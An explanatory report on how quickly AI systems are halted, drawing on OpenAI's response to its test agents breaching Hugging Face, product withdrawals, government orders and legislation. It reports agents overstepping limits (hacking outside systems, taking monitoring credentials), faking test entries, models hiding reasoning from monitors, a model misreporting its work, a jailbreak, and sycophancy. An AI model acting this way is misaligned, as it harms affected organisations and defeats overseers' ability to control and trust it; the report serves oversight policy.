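Execution looks much slower if it includes shutting down the research model. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had stopped all work with that family of models and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family, which had been getting little traffic. Finding every version took OpenAI about ten days from when it began stopping the tests, even though all of them were on computers it controlled.

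OpenAI has since installed monitoring that reads the agents' written reasoning. The company says, based on its own test after the incident, that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Detection would then have taken at most a little over two days instead of eleven and a half. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a real danger within 30 minutes.

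Hugging Face's response would have been far too slow in a scenario where AI agents must be stopped within hours, because the agents had administrator access within about 18 hours of first taking data. It would have been quick enough for most scenarios that allow weeks. OpenAI's twelve days would have used up most of a two-week deadline.

### How far the incident can be generalized

The agents were trying to pass a test, not to survive a shutdown or hide from OpenAI's staff. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the agents' transcripts, but these were small experiments, and the reasoning behind them concerned the scoring program. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Agents trying to avoid people would probably have been harder to detect, and might not have overloaded a server that people were bound to check.

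OpenAI had also tested without the safeguards it uses in its public products, to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that agents running with ChatGPT's instructions and software were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems in this test. An incident like this is therefore less likely with a public product, but people wouldn't necessarily respond to one any faster.

The evidence on the agents is more independent than the evidence on OpenAI's response. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and read unredacted transcripts, although they relied heavily on AI models to analyse the transcripts and caught those models making errors. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from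 their report, although METR says the report notes any important omission. The response times come from OpenAI itself, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. No outside investigator has confirmed Hugging Face's account, as noze points out.

Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. But one detailed case can't show how long it usually takes to respond to such an incident. OpenAI and Hugging Face both had security teams and AI tools, and many organizations that agents might attack have neither.

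## Company decisions to halt or withdraw a system

The company that runs an AI system can usually stop it sooner than anyone else can, because it controls the servers and doesn't need permission. In July 2026 OpenAI began stopping its tests within six hours of an alert. Halts of public products are easier to study than halts of internal tests, because users notice when a product disappears and the company often has to explain why.

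### Seven withdrawals

The table covers seven AI products or features that companies halted or restricted because of harmful or embarrassing output. It leaves out Anthropic's shutdown under a government order, which was not the company's own decision.

| System | Release or fault | Problem recognized | Decision | Halt complete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay | March 2016 | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Under 24 hours |
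| Google Gemini's images of people | Early February 2024 | By 22 February | By 22 February | 22 February | About 3 weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 27–28 April | About 29 April | About 5 days |
| xAI's Grok, posts | 7 July 2025, 11 p.m. Pacific time | Morning of 8 July | 8 July | 8 July, about 3 p.m. | 16 hours |
| xAI's Grok, images | Late December 2025 | By 3 January 2026 | 9 January (partial) | Incomplete on 15 January | Over 2 weeks |
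| Meta's Instagram image tool | 7 July 2026 | By 10 July | By 10 July | 10 July | 3 days |
| Google Earth's image tool | 30 July 2026 | By 31 July | By 31 July | 31 July | Under 24 hours |

Most of the totals start at release, and the first harm came somewhat later, so they slightly overstate the response time.

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter, where a group of users quickly got it to post racist messages. The BBC's *Tay* reports that Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours. By then, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, an average of more than one a second.

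OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest timeline. An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began the rollout on a Thursday and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, roughly three days into the five-day episode, staff could tell that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

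xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X. In July 2025, a code change accidentally brought back old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people, and Grok began praising Hitler. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the change happened at about 11 p.m. Staff saw the bad replies the next morning and started investigating at once, but Grok stayed online until about 3 p.m. If "morning" means before noon, staff took at least three hours to stop Grok after noticing the problem.

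Google's Gemini image tool had been out for about three weeks when its historically inaccurate pictures went viral. Google paused the generation of images of people that same week, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Raghavan (2024) explains in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense.

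Two of the 2026 withdrawals came within days of launch. Meta's tool, which let people generate images from a public Instagram account by mentioning its name, lasted three days (PYMNTS, *Meta Shuts Down AI Image Tool Following Backlash*, 2026). Google Earth's tool, which made imaginary landscapes from real places, was available for less than a day (Bonifacic, *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools*, 2026). Google removed it after seeing screenshots that appeared to break its rules (Schenck, *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*, 2026).

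In 2026, X was slow to restrict Grok's image tool, which people used to make sexualized pictures of real people, including children. After nearly a week of complaints, X blamed the users and announced no change to the tool, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On 9 January it limited image generation to paying subscribers. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who doubted that the price of a month's subscription would stop anyone. DW reports that X later said it had blocked all users from editing real people into revealing clothing. But on 15 January The Washington Times (2026) found that people without a subscription could still edit images. Execution times based on a company's announcements can therefore be shorter than the actual times.

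### The CrowdStrike update failure

The most damaging case involved ordinary software, which was withdrawn faster than any of the AI products. CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. It released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small configuration files, which helped Falcon recognize new kinds of attack, went out faster and without stages. An automatic checker examined each file first.

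At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a configuration file with 21 input fields for its Falcon software, which expected 20. A bug in CrowdStrike's checker let the file pass. CrowdStrike trusted the check because it had stress-tested this type of file in March and four earlier ones had worked. When Falcon loaded the new file, it tried to read past the end of its data, and Windows crashed.

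CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes, so computers that came online later were safe. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices had already crashed, an average of over 100,000 a minute. The rate was probably highest at the start, because computers already online could get the file first.

The withdrawal did not fix many of those computers, because they kept crashing before they could download the corrected file. People had to repair them by hand, following instructions in CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024). The company introduced an automated repair method on 22 July. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says that the number of Windows machines running Falcon that were online was over 97% of its pre-update level by the evening of 24 July, and about 99% by 29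 July. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to a full recovery.

CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its faulty update, and its customers took nearly 11 days, about 200 times as long, to undo most of the effects. The percentages also include machines that never crashed, so fewer than 97% of the crashed machines were back in service on 24 July.

### Stopping a cause and undoing its effects

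Response time is how long a company takes to stop a system from doing further harm. It doesn't include recovery, which means repairing the harm already done. A company can switch off an AI agent in a minute and still have to find the accounts it opened, the files it changed and the passwords it stole. The company also can't fully stop a system if copies are running on other people's machines, as they usually are with an open-weight model.

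Recovering from an agent's actions could be harder than recovering from the CrowdStrike failure. CrowdStrike knew which file to replace, and a crashed computer is easy to notice. An agent may have made a different change on each machine, and some changes may be hard to see.

A fast stop still reduces the amount of repair work, as does a staged release, which CrowdStrike adopted for its configuration files after the failure. If it had sent the file to 1% of machines first and waited, the mistake might have crashed about 80,000 computers instead of eight million. But CrowdStrike designed these files to counter new attacks quickly, and each stage delays that protection.

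### When the fault also blocks the repair

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's staff knew almost immediately that something was badly wrong but could not reach the machines they had to fix. Facebook (2021) explains that during routine maintenance, someone ran a command to check the capacity of its backbone, the network that links its data centers. The command disconnected all the data centers. A bug in the program that should have blocked dangerous commands let this one through.

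A safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which tell browsers where to find its sites, take themselves offline if they can't reach a data center. That makes sense when one server has a bad connection, but this time every server lost its connection and went offline, so Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp became unreachable.

Facebook's engineers lost remote access, including the backup route, when the network went down, and the loss of DNS broke many of the tools they would have used to investigate. The company had to send people to the data centers, where security measures slowed them in entering the buildings and changing the equipment. Once the network was back, they couldn't restart everything at once, because power use would have jumped by tens of megawatts, which could have damaged electrical systems. Earlier drills for large restarts helped, but none had simulated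 losing the whole backbone.

*Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by Martinho and Strickx, describes the outage as seen from outside, at the network company Cloudflare. It lasted about 5 hours and 40 minutes, from about 15:40 UTC until the site's address worked again at 21:20, and most of that time was spent carrying out the recovery.

An off switch for an AI system could fail in the same way if staff can use it only through the network or login system that the AI has disrupted. Facebook's outage was an accident, but an agent with administrator rights could lock staff out on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. In such a case, a separate, tested way into the system would save more time than a faster switch.

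### What lengthens the decision

Before the GPT-4o launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but its test scores were good and a trial group of users liked it. OpenAI had no formal rule that a concern about a model's personality could block a launch, so it weighed the testers' impressions against these results and went ahead. It has since changed its process so that such concerns can block a launch even when the results are good. People who see a problem can lose days if nobody has decided who may stop the system and on what evidence.

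Uncertainty about the fault also causes delay, because staff often want to understand a problem before taking drastic action. xAI investigated while Grok was still posting. Google first promised to fix Gemini's images and then paused them, as Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports. Stopping first and investigating afterwards would have been quicker in both cases. Stopping first is riskier when staff might stop the wrong part. In 2012, Knight Capital's staff removed the working code and made the company's losses worse.

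Halting a system can also harm the company and its customers. Google lost little by removing a day-old image tool from Google Earth, and hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. CrowdStrike couldn't simply switch Falcon off everywhere, because its customers would have lost their protection against attacks. As companies give agents more of their daily work, a sudden halt will probably be more like switching off Falcon than removing an image tool. A hospital whose agents schedule operations would need some other way to schedule them before the developer could safely cut the service.

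Companies can lessen this problem by keeping an earlier version ready, as OpenAI did, or by taking a partial measure first. OpenAI introduced a new system prompt about a day and a half before it completed the full rollback. But partial measures can also replace stopping, as the subscription rule for Grok's images did for several days.

A model is easiest to halt before its release, when no customer depends on it. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, explains that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes pushed ahead with a task without asking permission.

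### Models that stay inside the company

A company can still run a model internally after cancelling its release or withdrawing it from the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that the models have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. One proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some employees want to stop training new ones.

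An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face attack supports this, since the agents responsible were running in an internal test. Keeping a model internal protects against misuse by customers, but much less against harm the model causes on its own initiative.

Problems with an internal model could also take longer to detect. In most of the seven withdrawals, members of the public saw the bad output and complained, often within hours. Nobody outside the company sees an internal model's output, so the company's staff and monitoring systems have to find the problem themselves. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

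Deciding to halt an internal model may be no easier than halting a released one. It has no paying customers, but the company's own researchers may depend on it, and a halt could let a competitor get ahead. Some employees told Mills they fear that executives will put profit before safety. These employees are anonymous, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say they are prepared to slow down. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic says it delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

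### Fastest time, usual time and longest step

CrowdStrike's withdrawal was the fastest recorded here, at 78 minutes, and involved a single file with an obvious fault. The shortest exact time for an AI system is xAI's 16 hours, although Microsoft and Google may have acted faster with Tay and the Google Earth tool. The median for the seven cases is about three days.

Detecting the problem took longer than any other step for GPT-4o and probably for Gemini, as it did for OpenAI in July 2026. With Grok's images, X took longer to decide what to do than to notice the problem. When a company had firmly decided to switch off an AI product and still controlled its own systems, the shutdown took a day or less.

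## Government agency orders and reporting deadlines

A company that doesn't want to halt its system may still do so if a government agency orders it to. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order about its two newest models, and Anthropic cut off access to them worldwide less than five hours later.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and got it to identify weaknesses in software.

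Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, but according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government heard about it almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom he told the same day. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

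Accounts differ on how much notice Anthropic had. A source at the company told Axios that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. An official said that talks had begun early that day and that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Both models were still online at 2:30 p.m., when the reported deadline passed. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which doesn't mention the 90-minute deadline. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

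The 90-minute deadline applied to a demand made by telephone, and Anthropic did not meet it. The order took effect as soon as it arrived. By then Anthropic had known for at least 4 hours and 21 minutes that the government wanted the models offline, and it took about another 4 hours and 40 minutes to comply.

The government decided about a day after Jassy spoke with Bessent. The decision may have taken longer than that, because the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Detection time is harder to measure because nobody has identified a harmful act to count from. If we count from the release, detection took about two days and the whole response a little over three.

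### What the speed cost

The decision was quick partly because other departments did not formally review the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, confirmed this to Congress and said no such review was required, S&P Global (2026) reports. He denied that the order was based on a phone call and said the government makes its own assessments of the risks.

Those assessments are disputed. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it later tested other models and that several less capable ones found the same weaknesses the jailbreak had produced. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom it showed Amazon's report, also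 thought the government had overreacted.

The government took 18 days to lift the order. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, but the NSA and the government's AI testing center rejected their first changes as inadequate, according to an official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments.

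After a doubtful order made a widely used product unavailable for almost three weeks, officials may want more evidence before they sign the next one, and so take longer.

### A license requirement sent by letter

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a named company that it now needs a license to export something. US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before making it binding, which can take months. An is-informed letter skips these steps and binds the company immediately (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

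The letter required a license before any foreign national could use the models, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It did not order a shutdown, but the company couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it cut off everyone. According to the official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to say that the letter would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

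A company that knew its users' nationalities could have complied with the letter and kept serving Americans. A license requirement for foreign users also does little to restrict a model that a company runs for its own purposes. In late June, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Two weeks later, agents in an internal test, some of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into Hugging Face.

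The letter could have slowed the repair because, as Rozenshtein points out, a ban on access by foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Two weeks later, the government exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restrictions.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the department's two stated legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

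The main doubt is whether someone who sends a question to a model and gets an answer has received an export. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but users of Fable 5 never receive its weights or code. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and that advice is still on its website, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked this power.

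The government's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory could copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without seeing its weights. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply unconvincing because software already poses a similar problem under the rules. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States still doesn't count as an export.

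The regulation on military intelligence is also an odd basis for a ban on every foreign national, since most have no connection to an intelligence service. Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework plausible on its face, partly because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organization LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

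These doubts didn't slow the shutdown, because Anthropic complied first and objected publicly. A company that kept its models running while it challenged the order in court could have made the shutdown much slower. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for such orders, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act is one attempt to define the government's power more clearly.

### Clearing US airspace in 2001

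On 11 September 2001, hijackers took over the first of four airliners at about 8:14 a.m. Controllers in Boston realized roughly ten minutes later that it was a hijacking. At about 9:45, soon after news that a plane had hit the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered every aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. It was the first such order, and Ben Sliney gave it on his first day as national operations manager at the FAA's command center.

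About 4,500 aircraft were in the air. Controllers found each one somewhere to land, and by about 12:15 p.m. the skies over the mainland were clear of civilian traffic. The decision took about 80 minutes to make and two and a half hours to carry out.

The last hijacked plane had crashed at 10:03, more than two hours before the airspace was clear. Its hijackers ignored the controllers, and it crashed in a field because passengers fought back. The landing order couldn't force down a plane whose pilot refused to land, though it could have prevented further hijackings and would have made any plane that disobeyed easier to spot.

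### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on the morning of 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Another MAX had crashed in Indonesia the previous October. On the morning of 11 March, less than a day after the Ethiopian crash, China's aviation regulator ordered the country's airlines to stop flying the aircraft by 6 p.m. The European Union's regulator followed on 12 March.

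The FAA did not ground the planes until the afternoon of 13 March, about three and a half days after the crash. It had said earlier it saw no basis for a grounding, but changed its position when satellite data and wreckage pointed to similarities between the two accidents. The order took effect immediately, although planes already in the air could finish their flights.

All three regulators knew about the second crash within hours and had authority over airlines that would obey, but they differed in how much evidence they wanted before grounding the aircraft. The FAA's delay is much longer if measured from the first crash, which happened 135 days before the US grounding. In between, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying. It did not allow the MAX to carry passengers again until November 2020, so in this case too, lifting the order took much longer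 than imposing it.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority has twice ordered an AI company to stop handling Italians' personal data, with very different results. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The authority ordered OpenAI to stop ten days later, citing the exposure and objecting that the company had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked users in Italy within about a day of the announcement. It restored the service on 28 April, after making changes the authority had asked for.

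On 28 January 2025 the authority asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected, and gave it 20 days to reply. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block on 30 January, two days after its first question.

The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it could apparently still use it. The website also stayed reachable for at least some time. DeepSeek had published the weights of its main model ten days before the order. Anyone who had downloaded them could run the model without DeepSeek, and the order didn't apply to those copies.

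| Order | Time to decide | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| US airspace, 2001 | About 80 minutes | About 2.5 hours |
| 737 MAX in China, 2019 | Less than a day | About 9 hours |
| 737 MAX in the US, 2019 | About 3.5 days | Hours |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 10 days | About a day |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | 2 days | Never complete |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | About a day | Under 5 hours |

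### Incident-reporting deadlines

An agency has to learn of a problem before it can order a halt. Amazon's warning reached the government by chance, and several new laws require AI developers to report serious incidents themselves.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency services office. If there is imminent danger of death or injury, they must tell law enforcement or another suitable authority within 24 hours, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

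New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final version kept the deadline but changed the law's coverage to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

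Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets the deadlines in days. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request that developers restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine developers that refuse.

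The table compares each deadline with the July 2026 escalation, in which OpenAI's agents took just under 13 hours to go from access to one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines.

| Rule | Deadline | Deadline as a multiple of 13 hours |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger | 24 hours | 1.8 |
| EU code, severe disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 3.7 |
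| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 5.5 |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 9 |
| EU code, death of a person | 10 days | 18 |
| SB 53, other incidents | 15 days | 28 |

Even the shortest deadline is nearly twice as long as the escalation, and in practice the delay is longer because the deadline is counted from when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came almost six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, so even an immediate report would have been too late to help.

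OpenAI might not have had to report the July attack to California. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains that loss of control counts under SB 53 only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The attack injured nobody, and investigators found little sign that the agents tried to deceive OpenAI's staff. The attack fits the European code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches much better.

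Reports could still help in a scenario that unfolds over weeks. If a developer finds agents spreading through stolen cloud accounts, a report within three days could let an agency warn cloud companies before most of the copies are made. But the agency would need staff who can read the report and act on it the same day, and none of these deadlines covers how long officials take to respond.

### Why the fast orders needed a cooperative operator

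In every fast case, the agency gave an order and somebody else carried it out. Pilots landed the planes in 2001, airlines parked the 737 MAX, and engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic cut off their own users. None of the agencies could have done this work as quickly themselves. The short execution times therefore mostly show how quickly the operators could act once they had decided to obey.

A company can obey a legal order without agreeing with the agency. Anthropic argued against the telephone demand for hours and complied only when the letter came, warning of civil and criminal penalties. A large American company preparing to sell shares to the public has a great deal to lose by defying the Commerce Department. DeepSeek had much less to lose in Italy because its business was mainly elsewhere. An AI agent that has escaped its operators has no license or bank balance that a regulator can threaten.

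The operator also has to control the system. Fable 5's weights were on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran, so one letter was enough. If copies had been running elsewhere, the Commerce Department would have had to find out which other companies were running them and write to those companies too.

Officials may not know whom to send an order to. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only a week after the attack had ended. Until then, even an agency with full legal power to issue an order would not have known who should receive it.

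### Fastest time, usual time and longest step

The fastest case was the clearing of US airspace, which took about four hours from the first hijacking. For an AI system, the fastest order to take full effect was the one to Anthropic, little more than a day after the warning to Bessent. Among the five orders that took full effect, the median time from the first clear warning was a little over a day, and the slowest, Italy's order against ChatGPT, took about eleven days. The usual time is harder to estimate because these cases were all urgent, and routine regulation is far slower.

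In every case but two, deciding on the order took longer than carrying it out. The exceptions were the airspace closure, when 4,500 aircraft had to find somewhere to land, and the DeepSeek order, which never took full effect.

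## Legislation and court orders

The agencies that issued those orders already had the legal power to do so, or said they did. If no agency has the power to stop an AI system, a legislature can pass a law granting that power, or a judge can order whoever runs the system to stop it. Legislatures usually take months or years to pass a law, although a few have passed one in a day. A judge can act within hours, but only after somebody has filed a case.

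### How long ordinary laws take

Most proposals in the US Congress never become law. Members introduced 16,601 bills and resolutions in the Congress of 2019 to 2021, and about 330 of them (2%) became law, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *The work of the 116th Congress*. This rate is a little misleading because members propose many measures they don't expect to pass, and the text of a failed bill often becomes law as part of a bigger one. A bill's path varies widely, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) calls it "rarely predictable". Both chambers have to pass identical text, and the president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it.

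The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, took 11 months to become law. The first bill lapsed, as all bills do if Congress hasn't passed them by the end of its two-year term, and the sponsors had to start again. The second attempt took four months, from January to May 2025. Websites then had another year to set up a process for removing the images.

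The UK Parliament has no set time for passing a bill, according to the Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation*. Of the ordinary government bills listed in Parallel Parliament's *Government Bills currently before Parliament*, one reforming arbitration law took about seven months and one creating a new commissioner for the armed forces took about ten. Government bills are much more likely to become law than the average American bill, because the government usually has a majority in the House of Commons. The Hansard Society found that 34 of 56 government bills (61%) had become law about 14 months into the 2022–23 session, and some of the rest passed later.

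In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council of national governments must agree on the text. Laws completed between 2019 and 2024 took an average of 17 months if the two agreed at first reading and 39 months if they needed a second, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024). Its *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) reports that 86% passed at first reading, so the overall average was about 20 months.

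That average covers only procedures that ended in a law, so it excludes the 119 proposals listed in the European Parliament's *Pending draft legislation at the end of 9th term*, some of which had probably been waiting for years. EU proposals don't lapse at an election, but the Commission can withdraw them. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw its 2022 proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

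### The EU AI Act from proposal to application

The AI Act took more than three years to become law, and some of its main rules won't apply until more than six years after the Commission proposed them.

| Date | Step | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement | 2 years 7 months |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
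| 2 February 2025 | Bans on some uses of AI apply | 3 years 9 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those rules | 5 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 6 years 7 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside products apply | 7 years 3 months |

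ChatGPT came out 19 months after the EU AI Act was proposed. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add them during negotiations. The Act entered into force 39 months after it was proposed. METR found that the length of task an AI model can complete has doubled every 6.4 months since 2019, and at that rate it grows almost 70-fold in 39 months.

The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses loans, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay (Euronews, 2025). According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason was that the technical standards companies needed to turn the legal requirements into working procedures might not be ready. The law firm Cooley reports that the law delaying the rules entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before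 the original deadline.

The delaying law took about eight months, which suggests that the EU can legislate fairly quickly when it has a deadline and most of the parties agree. It also took effect almost immediately, since nobody needed time to prepare for a postponement. Lawmakers partly chose the long wait before the high-risk rules apply, and they could choose a shorter one in an emergency.

### Laws passed in days

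Four emergency laws are among the fastest that the US Congress and the UK Parliament have passed.

| Law | From introduction to law | From an early sign of trouble to law |
|---|---|---|
| US Emergency Banking Act, 1933 | Under 9 hours | 23 days after Michigan closed its banks |
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | 3 days | 45 days after the attacks of 11 September |
| UK Coronavirus Act, 2020 | 6 days | 54 days after the UK confirmed its first cases |
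| UK Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, 2025 | Under a day | 16 days after British Steel announced plans to close its blast furnaces |

Congress met at noon on 9 March 1933, during a run on the banks, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Emergency Banking Act at 8:36 that evening. The act gave the government power to decide which banks were sound enough to reopen. The Steel Act let British ministers take control of a steelworks in Scunthorpe whose Chinese owner was letting it run out of raw materials. The damage there could have been irreversible, because a blast furnace that goes cold may be impossible to restart.

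Almost everyone who could have delayed these laws agreed that they were necessary. The Senate passed the Emergency Banking Act by 73 votes to 7 and the PATRIOT Act by 98 to 1. The House of Commons passed both British bills without a formal vote.

Officials also already had much of the text or the ideas for three of the laws. Treasury and Federal Reserve officials had worked on bank plans under the previous president, Herbert Hoover. The Justice Department had wanted many of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers for years. After an exercise in 2016, British officials had drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic, which they adapted for the coronavirus. The Steel Act had no such history, but it was only a few pages long.

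Lawmakers then cut short the usual procedure. In 1933 most members of the House of Representatives had no copy of the bill, so a clerk read it aloud, and the House debated it for about 40 minutes. In 2001 the House passed the final PATRIOT Act under a rule that limits debate to 40 minutes and forbids amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. A fast-tracked British bill goes through every normal stage on a shorter timetable, according to the Institute for Government. For the Steel Act, Parliament came back from its Easter break and completed all the stages in one Saturday.

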